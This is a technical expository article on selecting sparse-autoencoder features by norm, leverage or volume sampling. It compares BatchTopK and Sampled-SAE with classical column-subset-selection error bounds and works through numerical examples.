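# Norm, leverage and volume sampling for selecting interpretable features: error bounds and blind spots

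## Sparse dictionaries and the problem of choosing columns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary may have millions of entries, called features or latents, so some methods restrict it to a limited set. A simple way to choose the set is to keep the features with the largest activations across the data.

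Researchers in randomized linear algebra, which uses random choices to speed up work with large matrices, have studied a task of the same form for more than twenty years. They pick a few columns of a matrix to stand for all of them, and they have proved bounds on the error that various ways of picking can cause. How far those proofs help with feature dictionaries depends on what the columns are, so this section starts by describing the dictionaries.

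### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for every token at each layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector has 512 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

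The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain that the overlap does limited damage when few features are present on any one input, because a nonlinear decoder can then suppress most of the interference. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for these directions with sparse dictionary learning. Given many vectors, this technique finds a dictionary such that each vector is approximately a combination of a few entries. Classical methods run a new search for the right combination for each vector, which is too slow for modern models. An SAE has a trained encoder that predicts the combination in one pass.

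Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up the TopK version. For an activation vector x, written as a row, it computes

z = TopK((x − b)E), then x̂ = zD + b.

Multiplying by the encoder matrix E gives every feature a raw score, the pre-activation. TopK keeps the K largest scores as the activations and sets the others to zero. Each row of D is one feature's direction, its decoder vector. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation, adds up the results, and adds back the offset b to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, with no separate sparsity penalty because TopK already makes the activations sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 to 150 as a common range for K. (BatchTopK, a variant, sets one limit on the total number of activations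 across a batch of tokens.) Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million features.

Gao and colleagues rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step. This is important for selection by size because it puts the activations of different features on the same scale, so an activation of 3 in any feature moves the reconstruction by a distance of 3. Older SAEs needed the rescaling because their training penalised large activations, and training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, so the rescaling is optional, but it lowered the reconstruction error slightly and they kept it.

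Researchers interpret features as concepts because features tend to fire on recognisable kinds of text. To label a feature, they collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the model's activity lowered the prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other prediction. Features in larger models can be more abstract. Shu and colleagues mention one for "sycophantic praise" in Claude 3 Sonnet.

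The evidence for this reading is decent on average but uneven across layers and features. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from sample texts, then predict from that description alone where the feature would fire on other texts. They scored the feature by the correlation between its predicted and true activations. In early layers, SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and principal components, but by layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer their advantage had nearly gone. The first five features in one dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57. Shi and colleagues caution that the network need not use a feature that words describe well, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.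 Below, "interpretable" means only that a person can put a sensible label on the feature.

### The code matrix and the energy of a feature

Running the encoder over N tokens produces the code matrix Z, which has one row per token and one column per feature. The product ZD reconstructs all N activation vectors, up to the offset b. Most features in a large dictionary fire rarely. With 32,768 features and K set to 32, at most one entry of Z in 1,024 is nonzero, so the average feature fires on about 0.1% of tokens.

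Feature j has a column zⱼ and a decoder vector dⱼ, and it contributes the matrix zⱼdⱼᵀ to the reconstruction. The squared Frobenius norm of this matrix (the sum of its squared entries) is ‖zⱼ‖²‖dⱼ‖². Since dⱼ has length 1, this equals ‖zⱼ‖², the energy of the feature. Without the unit-length convention, the energy would be arbitrary, because doubling dⱼ and halving zⱼ would cut it to a quarter without changing the reconstruction. Even with the convention, the energy only measures each contribution alone, and contributions can reinforce or cancel each other when their decoder vectors overlap.

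Two quantities determine the energy. Let pⱼ be the firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and let sⱼ² be its mean squared activation on those tokens. The column has N·pⱼ nonzero entries, their squares average sⱼ², and the zeros add nothing, so

‖zⱼ‖² = N · pⱼ · sⱼ².

A feature that fires on 2% of tokens at strength 1 has an energy of 0.02 × 1² = 0.02 per token. Energy is proportional to frequency and to the square of strength, so a feature that fires a tenth as often as another has the same energy if it fires √10 ≈ 3.2 times as strongly.

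Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, whose Sampled-SAE method scores features by column norm among other measures, designed synthetic data around two firing frequencies, 2% and 20%, and two strengths, 1.0 and 0.2. Putting the four combinations through the formula gives:

| Feature | Fires on | Strength | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and strong | 20% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
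| Rare and strong | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Frequent and weak | 20% | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Rare and weak | 2% | 0.2 | 0.0008 |

The rare, strong feature has two and a half times the energy of the frequent, weak one. Ranking by norm would therefore keep the rare feature and drop the one that fires ten times as often. Selecting by norm thus differs from selecting by frequency, and how the two relate in a given dictionary depends on how feature strength varies with frequency.

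### Two meanings of "low-frequency"

The term "low-frequency features" can mean either rare features or weak directions. A rare feature has a small pⱼ, which is a property of a single column. A weak direction depends on how columns combine, and defining it requires the singular value decomposition.

That decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple layers:

Z = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

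Each right singular vector vᵢ is a unit-length mixture of features, and uᵢ is the pattern of that mixture over the tokens. The singular value σᵢ is the strength of the layer, and σᵢ² is its energy. The squared singular values add up to the total energy of Z, as do the column energies. A weak direction is a vᵢ with a small σᵢ.

Two frequent, strong features can produce a weak singular direction. Suppose that features a and b each fire at strength 1 on 20% of tokens, and that they share 98% of those tokens. Each has an energy of 0.2 per token, and the inner product of their columns is 0.196 per token. Their two singular directions are an equal mixture of a and b, with an energy of 0.2 + 0.196 = 0.396, and the difference between a and b, with an energy of 0.2 − 0.196 = 0.004.

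Suppose we add a feature c that fires at strength 1 on 2% of tokens, never on the same token as a or b. Its column is orthogonal to theirs, so c is its own singular direction, with an energy of 0.02, five times that of the weak direction. A theorem about weak directions therefore need not apply to rare features, which accounts for much of the difficulty in carrying matrix results over to dictionaries.

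### Choosing columns

Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas (2008), in *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Column Subset Selection Problem*, define the task as follows. Given a matrix and a number k, choose k columns, collect them in a matrix C, and make the remainder

‖Z − CC⁺Z‖

as small as possible over all choices. Here C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. Multiplying by CC⁺ projects each column of Z onto the span of the chosen ones, that is, replaces it with the best available linear combination of them. Chosen columns come back exactly. The square of the remainder is the projection error, and it counts only what the chosen columns together cannot rebuild. Dropping a feature costs nothing if the others can reproduce its column.

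Trying every choice is hopeless at the size of a dictionary: there are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to pick 32 columns out of 32,768. Algorithms therefore settle for a good choice, and a good choice needs a benchmark. The singular values supply it. Cut the decomposition off after k layers and the result, Zₖ, is the closest matrix of rank k to Z. Its squared error,

‖Z − Zₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …,

is the best rank-k error. Since CC⁺Z has rank at most k, no choice of k columns can do better.

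The top k singular vectors achieve the benchmark exactly, but they are hard to interpret. Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2007), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, imagine a dataset about people in which an important singular vector is half of age, minus 0.71 of height, plus half of income. This vector summarizes the data efficiently but has no clear meaning. Their practical example is genetics, where a biologist may understand one gene much better than a weighted sum of 6,000. They cite three biologists who called such vectors "completely artificial" and asked for a basis made of actual measurements. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, remark that in many applications the main goal is the chosen subset and the approximation is secondary. Their examples include feature selection and the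 search for informative genetic markers.

The argument applies even more strongly to a code matrix Z, because its columns are the units that researchers have labelled. A singular vector of Z could combine thousands of these units with positive and negative weights, mixing features that the autoencoder had separated, such as apostrophes and sycophantic praise.

Using actual columns can increase the error, as features a and b show. For these two features alone and k = 1, the best rank-1 error is 0.004 per token, the energy of the weak direction. Keeping column a instead leaves an error of 0.2 × (1 − 0.98²) = 0.0079, the part of b that remains after projection, which is almost exactly twice as much. Boutsidis and colleagues quote a theorem that every matrix contains k columns with a projection error at most k + 1 times the best rank-k error. Its proof relies on volume sampling, which draws whole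 sets of columns according to the volume they span. For k = 1 the factor is 2, so this example is close to the worst case for an optimal choice.

### What a guarantee can promise

Results about practical algorithms take three main forms.

- An additive guarantee limits the projection error to the best rank-k error plus a small fraction ε of the total energy of the matrix.
- A relative guarantee limits the projection error to the best rank-k error times a factor such as 1 + ε, often on condition that the algorithm may keep somewhat more than k columns.
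- A spectral guarantee limits the largest singular value of the remainder, and so the error in the worst-fitted direction instead of the total.

Additive and relative error bounds look similar but can differ greatly. If the best rank-k error is 1% of the total energy and ε is 0.05, the additive bound allows an error of 6% of the total, while the relative bound allows 1.05%. Drineas and colleagues note that sampling columns by their norms gives additive bounds. They obtained relative bounds by sampling according to the top singular vectors, an early use of what are now called leverage scores. Epperly and colleagues have a more general objection to norm sampling. In a least-squares problem, a change of coordinates can alter the row norms without changing the best achievable fit, so the norms cannot measure a row's importance to the fit.

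Suppose a method may keep two of the three features a, b and c. Selecting by norm keeps a and b, which have energy 0.2 each, and drops c, which has energy 0.02. Since a and b don't help reconstruct c, the projection error is the full 0.02 per token. Keeping a and c would reduce the error to 0.0079, because a nearly reproduces b. The best rank-2 error is 0.004, so a relative bound with a factor of 2 allows an error of at most 0.008 and rules out the selection by norm. The total energy is 0.42, so an additive bound with ε = 0.05 allows an error of 0.004 + 0.021 = 0.025, which a method can satisfy even if it loses c entirely.

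A real dictionary has thousands of columns with far messier overlaps, and c might be the one feature an auditor was looking for. What is the most a method can lose by keeping features by norm, and which features does it lose?

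## How sparse autoencoder features are selected by norm

A TopK autoencoder keeps the largest activations on each token. Selecting by column norm adds an earlier step that keeps or drops whole features for many tokens at once. Oozeer and colleagues added this step in Sampled-SAE to correct a suspected fault in BatchTopK, a variant that sets one limit on activations for a whole batch.

### BatchTopK

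TopK gives every token exactly K features, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removes that restriction. The method takes a batch of B tokens, keeps the K·B largest pre-activations across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Tokens still get K features on average, but some may get many more than others.

Suppose K = 2 and a batch holds two tokens. The first token has pre-activations of 9, 8, 7 and 1, and the second has 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 8 on the first token and 3 and 2 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3. If the decoder vectors are orthogonal and each pre-activation is the correct coefficient for its direction, dropping an activation of size a adds a² to the squared error. Keeping the 7 instead of the 2 then lowers the squared error by 49 − 4 = 45,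 and no other choice of four entries does better. Real decoder vectors are not orthogonal, so the rule is a heuristic.

BatchTopK seems to work well. On activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that it had lower reconstruction error than TopK at the same average number of active features. The number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the markers that open a sequence, where the model has read no text yet. The comparison with JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, was less clear. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every K they tried, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at K = 16. They did not measure interpretability.

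After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise the features active on a token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. *BatchTopK*, an earlier blog post on the method, reports that this change improved performance slightly. It also reports that applying BatchTopK to an autoencoder trained with TopK, or the reverse, worked badly. The selection rule affects what the dictionary learns, so a researcher cannot freely swap rules after training.

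BatchTopK is still widely used. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends it as a good default in the open-source library dictionary_learning, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every autoencoder in its experiments.

### The activation lottery

Oozeer and colleagues argue that BatchTopK risks an "activation lottery", in which rare features with very large activations crowd out more informative features with smaller ones. Under TopK, a feature with a pre-activation of 1.5 is active on any token where that value is among the K largest. BatchTopK instead applies one cutoff to the whole batch. If the cutoff is 2, a feature whose pre-activation never exceeds 1.5 is never active, even if it reaches 1.5 on half of all tokens.

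A handful of rare features cannot dominate the selection, because a feature uses one activation from the batch's budget for each token on which it is active, however strongly it fires. Sampled-SAE's experiments used K = 60, batches of 4,096 tokens and a dictionary of 65,536 features, which gives each batch a budget of 245,760 activations. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens uses about four of these. Filling half the budget would take 30,000 such features, or 46% of the dictionary. If some features do dominate, then either a very large number of rare features must fire strongly or the dominant features must be fairly common.

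In the orthogonal case, keeping the largest activations gives the smallest possible error, so the features that BatchTopK drops are less informative for reconstruction. If they are valuable, it must be in some other way. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that frequent features of moderate strength may be interpretable, but concede that they did not compare these with rare, strong features.

There is some independent evidence of crowding out, though it comes from TopK autoencoders. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines dictionaries of 8,192 features on activations from Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. At the start of training, the median pre-activation variance of features that fired at least once was 2.9 times that of features that never fired. A weaker feature that rises and falls with a stronger one never outranks it, because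 both peak on the same inputs. But some low-variance features survived by peaking on inputs where the dominant features were only moderately active. These results support the view that strong features can shut out weak ones, but they give no reason to think that the strong ones are rare.

### Sampled-SAE step by step

Sampled-SAE puts a limit on which features may compete for the budget. For each batch, it does the following:

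1. Compute the table of pre-activations, A = (X − b)E, with one row for each of the B tokens in the batch and one column for each feature.
2. Give every feature j a score based on its whole column aⱼ.
3. Keep the K·l features with the highest scores as the candidate pool, and set all other columns to zero.
4. Apply BatchTopK inside the pool, keeping the K·B largest entries that remain.
5. Reconstruct the batch from the surviving activations, X̂ = ZD + b.
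6. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error, then start again with new scores on the next batch.

The number l sets the size of the pool. At l = 1 the pool has K columns of B entries each, which equals the budget of K·B, so step 4 removes nothing and every token in the batch is reconstructed from the same K features. With K = 60, all the reconstructions in a batch, after subtracting the offset b, lie in a space of at most 60 dimensions, while the activations have 768. This is close to column subset selection with k = K, except that the reconstruction comes from the trained decoder rather than the best possible projection.

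As l grows, the pool of candidate features grows and BatchTopK keeps a smaller share of their entries, 1/l. At l = 5, there are 300 candidates and BatchTopK keeps a fifth of their entries. From l = 13 upwards, the pool has more features than the activations have dimensions, so its size alone no longer restricts what the decoder can reconstruct. When l reaches the dictionary size divided by K, about 1,092 here, the pool contains every feature and the method is plain BatchTopK. The largest l that Oozeer and colleagues trained with was 100, which gives 6,000 candidates, or 9% of the dictionary. No single l was best on all their measures.

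The paper's abstract describes step 4 as a selection across the batch, as above, but its conclusion describes a "row-wise" selection, which would give each token its own K features. The two versions are the same at l = 1, but only the batch-wide one becomes BatchTopK at the largest l.

The scores are recomputed for every batch, so a feature left out of one pool can enter the next, and over a long text the autoencoder may use far more than K·l features. During training, however, an excluded feature has zero activation on the whole batch, so the reconstruction error provides no signal for improving it, while the features in the pool continue to be trained. An auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 can revive features that have stopped firing. In classical column selection, the choice of columns doesn't change the matrix, which is fixed beforehand.

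The pool also brings back the dependence on other tokens that BatchTopK's threshold had removed. A single threshold can replace a ranking of activations, but deciding which features belong in the pool requires statistics from a batch. Oozeer and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

### The four scores

Write aᵢⱼ for the pre-activation of feature j on token i. Sampled-SAE has four ways of scoring a column, given here with the usual definition of entropy:

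- **L2 norm:** ‖aⱼ‖ = √(Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²).
- **Squared L2 norm:** ‖aⱼ‖² = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ².
- **Entropy:** −Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, where qᵢⱼ = |aᵢⱼ| / Σₜ|aₜⱼ| is token i's share of the column's total activity.
- **Uniform:** the same score for every feature, with a random choice of K·l features as the pool.

The L2 norm and its square always produce the same pool, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers and step 3 depends only on the order. The training settings also list a constant λ = 0.01 for the squared score, but neither adding a constant to every squared norm q nor replacing each q with q/(q + λ) changes the ranking. Sampled-SAE therefore has three distinct rules. Any difference between runs labelled "L2" and "squared L2" must come from something else, such as random variation or a detail of the code.

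Entropy measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the tokens. A feature that is equally active on m tokens and silent on the others has an entropy of log m, regardless of how strong its activations are. Selecting by entropy therefore favors features that are active on many tokens. Its weakness is that a feature with a tiny constant activation on every token gets the highest possible score.

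### Which features the norm favours

Oozeer and colleagues illustrate the purpose of norm scoring with two features, one with strength 10 on 50% of tokens and the other with strength 100 on 5%. They say that the frequent feature gets the higher score and that norm scoring therefore counteracts the lottery.

The energy formula gives the opposite answer. The frequent feature's squared norm per token is 0.5 × 10² = 50, and the rare feature's is 0.05 × 100² = 500. After taking square roots, the rare feature's value is still larger, at about 22.4 compared with 7.1.

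We can look for a score that favours the frequent feature by replacing the square with a general exponent r and comparing p·sʳ, where p is the firing frequency and s is the strength.

| Score per token | Strength 10 on 50% | Strength 100 on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency (r = 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Mean square root (r = ½) | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation (r = 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Squared norm (r = 2) | 50 | 500 |

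The frequent feature's score is 10¹⁻ʳ times the rare one's, so the two tie when the exponent r is 1, and the frequent feature scores higher only when r is below 1. The frequent feature would also score higher by entropy. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, it is active on 2,048 and scores about 7.6, while the rare feature is active on about 205 and scores about 5.3.

Norm scoring penalises rarity to some extent. BatchTopK compares single activations, so an activation of 100 outranks an activation of 10 no matter how often either feature fires. Under norm scoring, a feature of strength 10 overtakes one of strength 100 if it fires more than 100 times as often. In the example, the strong feature would fall behind if it fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. That is not unusually rare in a dictionary of 65,536 features with K = 60, where the average feature fires on about 0.09% of tokens. A norm-based pool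 can therefore remove some of the rare, strong features behind the supposed lottery, but it can also admit many of them, depending on how much stronger they are than the rest.

### Scores computed before the zeros

The equations for Sampled-SAE compute the scores from pre-activations, before the autoencoder sets small and negative values to zero. A pre-activation of −5 therefore adds as much to the norm as one of +5, although it adds nothing to the reconstruction.

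Setting negative pre-activations to zero before computing norms can reverse a ranking. Suppose feature f has a pre-activation of +3 on 10% of tokens and −3 on the other 90%, while feature g has +5 on 30% and 0 elsewhere. The squared norm per token is 9 for f and 7.5 for g, so f ranks higher. If negative values are first set to zero, f falls to 0.9 and g stays at 7.5, so g ranks higher.

Sampled-SAE builds on the dictionary_learning library. In the copy of that library that Pach, Karthik and colleagues published with *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the encoder applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, before ranking the activations across the batch. If Sampled-SAE computes its scores from the ReLU output, negative values have no effect, and its equations describe a slightly different method from the one used in the experiments. The library's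 code doesn't show whether Sampled-SAE does this, because scoring is the part that Sampled-SAE adds.

*AbsTopK* calls the restriction to non-negative activations a fundamental limitation of existing SAEs. Counting both signs in the norm would make sense in an autoencoder that could use both. With a non-negative encoder, though, Sampled-SAE would score features partly on negative values that it then discards.

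Even with ReLU applied first, the score differs from a feature's energy in the code matrix Z because it includes small positive values that BatchTopK later removes. A feature with a pre-activation of 0.5 on half the tokens scores 0.125 per token, while a feature with a pre-activation of 5 on 0.4% of tokens scores 0.1. If the batch cutoff is 2, the first feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction but is still chosen for the pool ahead of the second. An error bound for choosing columns of Z by norm would not directly apply to a pool chosen from the denser matrix of values before BatchTopK.

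### A ranking without random draws

Sampled-SAE selects features at random only under the uniform score. Under the norm scores, it ranks the features and takes the top K·l. Most classical results on norm-based selection instead concern random draws, in which any column with a nonzero norm can be selected.

In the example, drawing one of the two features with probability proportional to squared norm would pick the frequent feature one time in 11. Drawing in proportion to the norm itself would pick it about one time in four, so the choice between the L2 norm and its square would matter under random sampling. Ranking by either one picks the rare feature every time. The pool can still vary from batch to batch as the text changes, but this variation comes from the data and doesn't follow probabilities that a proof could use.

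Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that Sampled-SAE approximates features better than BatchTopK, and no adversarial examples (inputs constructed to make BatchTopK perform badly). They also found "no strong justification for any particular scoring function". They chose mostly norms and entropy. They suspect that scores with better geometric properties could find more distinctive features, but leave the theory of such scores to future work.

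## What can be proved about selection by norm

Selection by norm has guarantees in two settings simpler than the Sampled-SAE method of Oozeer and colleagues. If a researcher deletes features from a trained autoencoder and changes nothing else, the energy of the deleted features bounds the resulting error. If an algorithm draws columns at random by norm and may then recombine them freely, a 1998 theorem bounds the projection error. Sampled-SAE fits neither setting, because it takes the largest norms without a random draw and its decoder keeps changing. When a method keeps the columns with the largest norms and then recombines them, its error can be almost as large as the whole matrix.

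### Deleting features from a fixed autoencoder

Suppose a researcher deletes a set R of features and leaves all other activations and decoder vectors unchanged. The reconstruction loses the term Z_R D_R, where Z_R contains the deleted columns of the code matrix and D_R contains the matching decoder vectors. The following bound on this loss is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

On a single token, the deleted activations form a row z, and the reconstruction loses the vector zD_R. Multiplying by D_R lengthens a vector by at most the spectral norm ‖D_R‖₂, which is the largest singular value of D_R. The squared loss on that token is therefore at most ‖D_R‖₂²‖z‖². Adding up all the tokens gives

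‖Z_R D_R‖² ≤ ‖D_R‖₂² · (total energy of the deleted features).

The factor ‖D_R‖₂² depends only on the angles between the deleted decoder vectors. If they are orthogonal, the factor is 1 and the loss equals the deleted energy. If they are all parallel, the factor is the number of deleted features. For example, deleting two features that have the same decoder vector and are both active at strength 1 moves the reconstruction by a distance of 2. The loss is then 2² = 4, twice their combined energy.

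A large dictionary has more features than dimensions, so its decoder vectors can't all be orthogonal. The squared lengths of m unit vectors add up to m. If the vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, each dimension gets a share of m/d, which is the squared spectral norm of the whole dictionary. For the 65,536 features and 768 dimensions in Sampled-SAE's experiments, m/d is about 85. If the vectors spread unevenly, the squared spectral norm is larger. In either case, no subset of the features can have a larger squared spectral norm than the whole dictionary.

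Sparsity also limits the factor. If r of the deleted features are active on a token, the factor for that token is at most r, even if their decoder vectors are all parallel. In a TopK autoencoder with K = 60, the factor never exceeds 60, but this bound doesn't apply to BatchTopK, which sets no limit per token. A bound of 60 is still weak, because deleted features with 1% of the total energy could cause a squared loss equal to 60% of that energy. Such a loss would require 60 deleted features with parallel decoder vectors to fire equally strongly on the same tokens. If the deleted features that fire together have nearly orthogonal decoder vectors, the factor is close to 1.

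For a given number of deletions, keeping the features with the largest norms minimizes the deleted energy. If the decoder vectors are orthogonal, it also minimizes the loss. This is a good argument for using norms to prune a finished autoencoder. The argument doesn't extend to Sampled-SAE, where BatchTopK reassigns the freed activations to other features and further training changes the decoder.

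### Drawing columns at random

With a fixed decoder, the kept features can't compensate for the deleted ones. Column subset selection allows them to, because it measures the error after the best recombination of the kept columns. In an autoencoder, this means giving the kept features new decoder vectors, the rows of C⁺ZD. By the same argument as before, the squared change in the reconstructed activations is then at most ‖D‖₂² times the projection error of Z.

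Frieze, Kannan and Vempala (1998), in *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations*, proved the original bound for norm sampling. They sampled rows, but turning the matrix on its side gives the same result for columns. The algorithm makes s independent draws, and each draw picks column j with probability Pⱼ = ‖zⱼ‖²/‖Z‖². A column can come up more than once, so the draws may yield fewer than s distinct columns. Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues (2006), in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling*, give the bound in a convenient form:

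expected projection error ≤ best rank-k error + (k/s) · ‖Z‖².

Boutsidis (2011), in *Topics in Matrix Sampling Algorithms*, states it for columns with the same constant, k/s. The proof uses the sampled columns to estimate each of the k strongest directions of Z. The singular value decomposition gives σᵢuᵢ = Zvᵢ, so σᵢuᵢ is a weighted sum of all the columns, with the entries of vᵢ as weights. The estimate works like an opinion poll in which some people are more likely to be asked and their answers count for less:

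1. When a draw picks column j, record the vector vᵢⱼzⱼ/Pⱼ. On average over the random draw, this equals σᵢuᵢ, because the division by Pⱼ cancels the probability of picking j.
2. The mean squared length of the recorded vector is the sum over all columns of vᵢⱼ²‖zⱼ‖²/Pⱼ. The ratio ‖zⱼ‖²/Pⱼ is ‖Z‖² for every column and vᵢ has length 1, so the sum is ‖Z‖².
3. Let wᵢ be the average of the s recorded vectors. Its expected squared distance from σᵢuᵢ is (‖Z‖² − σᵢ²)/s, which is less than ‖Z‖²/s.
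4. Form the approximation w₁v₁ᵀ + … + wₖvₖᵀ. The vectors vᵢ are orthogonal, so its squared error is the sum of the k estimation errors plus the best rank-k error. The expected total is at most the bound.
5. Every wᵢ is a combination of sampled columns. Projecting Z onto the span of those columns gives the best such approximation, so its error is no larger.

Step 2 is the reason for using squared norms. Under uniform sampling, for example, a large column would rarely be drawn but would add a very large vector when it was, so the estimates would vary far more.

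The bound holds on average over many runs. Frieze and colleagues' version holds with probability at least 9/10, but its additive term is ten times as large. They also allow inexact norms. If every column's probability is at least c times the exact value, for some c below 1, the additive term grows by a factor of 1/c. Wang and Singh (2015), in *Provably Correct Algorithms for Matrix Column Subset Selection with Selectively Sampled Data*, use this result to estimate the norms from a fraction of each column's entries. They bound the error instead of its square, so they need a number of draws proportional to k/ε² for an additive term of ε‖Z‖. For the squared error, k/ε draws give an expected additive term of ε‖Z‖².

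If Sampled-SAE drew its features at random, a pool with K = 60 and l = 100 would take 6,000 draws. The expected projection error would then be at most the best rank-60 error plus 1% of the total energy. The additive term would be 20% at l = 5 and 100% at l = 1, where the bound would be useless because no projection error can exceed the total energy. The theorem holds for every k, so for the 300 draws at l = 5, the expected error would also be at most the best rank-6 error plus 2% of the total energy.

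An additive term of 1% can still be larger than the entire energy of a rare feature. Wang and Singh point out that the additive bound also allows an error even if the matrix has rank exactly k. *Sublinear Time Eigenvector Approximation via Column Sampling* (Bhattacharjee, Musco and Rutkowski, 2026) uses norm sampling to approximate the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix A. Its guarantee is similarly restricted to strong directions. It covers only eigenvalues of size at least ε‖A‖, and there can be at most 1/ε² of these however large the matrix is.

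### Taking the largest norms

In 2011, Boutsidis listed as an open question whether any deterministic algorithm could achieve a similar additive bound. Top-norm selection is deterministic and has no such bound in general, but it is optimal if the columns are orthogonal. In that case the kept columns cannot reproduce any part of the others, so the projection error is the energy of the dropped columns. The squared singular values are then the column energies, so keeping the k largest columns achieves the best rank-k error.

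Activations are non-negative, so two columns of a code matrix are orthogonal only if the two features never fire on the same token. An autoencoder that uses several features per token therefore has some pairs of columns that aren't orthogonal. But rare features that fire independently are nearly orthogonal. If two such features each fire at a constant strength on 0.1% of tokens, the cosine of the angle between their columns is about 0.001. Projecting either column onto the other then captures only about a millionth of its squared norm.

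A researcher can check how much top-norm selection could lose on a particular code matrix. Its projection error is at most the energy of the dropped columns, which is the total energy minus the energy of the kept ones. The best rank-k error is the total energy minus the energy of the k strongest singular directions. Subtracting one from the other gives

excess error ≤ (energy of the k strongest directions) − (energy of the k kept columns).

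If the difference is small, top-norm selection is close to optimal for that matrix. The selection may still be good when the difference is large, because the kept columns may reproduce much of the dropped ones.

Cortinovis and Kressner (2019), in *Low-rank approximation in the Frobenius norm by column and row subset selection*, prove another error bound for k = 1. If the largest column has at least as much energy as all the others combined, choosing it gives at most twice the best rank-1 error. To meet this condition in a dictionary with thousands of features, a single feature would need at least half of the total energy.

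Cortinovis and Kressner warn against drawing too many conclusions from this result, and describe a matrix whose smallest column is the best single choice. One version has the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.0001). The third column points halfway between the other two and leaves an error of 1.00005, while either large column leaves 1.0001. Selecting by norm therefore makes the worst choice for k = 1, but the error is almost the same. For k = 2, it selects the two large columns, which are the best pair and leave an error of 10⁻⁸. A method that adds the best available column at each step would start with the third column and end with an error of about 10⁻⁴.

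### Duplicates crowd out other features

Top-norm selection has a much larger error when large columns are redundant. For example, suppose four columns have squared norms of 100, 100, 50 and 1. The first two are parallel, so these features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions, and all other pairs are orthogonal. For k = 2, selecting by norm keeps columns 1 and 2. Column 2 adds nothing to column 1, and columns 3 and 4 are lost entirely, so the projection error is 50 + 1 = 51. Keeping columns 1 and 3 would leave an error of 1, which is the best possible for rank 2.

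As we shrink column 4 toward zero, the best error also shrinks toward zero, but the error of top-norm selection never falls below 50. Top-norm selection therefore has no guarantee that its error is within a fixed multiple of the best error.

Whether choosing columns 1 and 2 is a mistake depends on the decoder. If the four features have fixed, orthogonal decoder vectors, feature 1 can't take over feature 2's contribution, even though the two always fire together.

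| Features kept | Projection error, with kept features recombined freely | Loss with a fixed orthogonal decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (largest norms) | 51 | 51 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 101 |

With the fixed decoder, selecting by norm is best, with about half the loss of the alternative. If the decoder can adapt, the ranking reverses. Sampled-SAE's decoder does adapt, so duplicates could waste places in the candidate pool. A hundred features with nearly proportional activations could fill a third of a 300-feature pool while adding little more than one dimension to the span of its columns.

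Random sampling by norm can also fail when the large rows or columns are nearly linearly dependent, as Epperly and colleagues note. In the four-column matrix, each draw has an 80% chance of picking column 1 or 2. Two draws give a best pair only 32% of the time, and the expected error is 41.3, not much better than the 51 from ranking. With ten draws, the expected error falls to 6.4.

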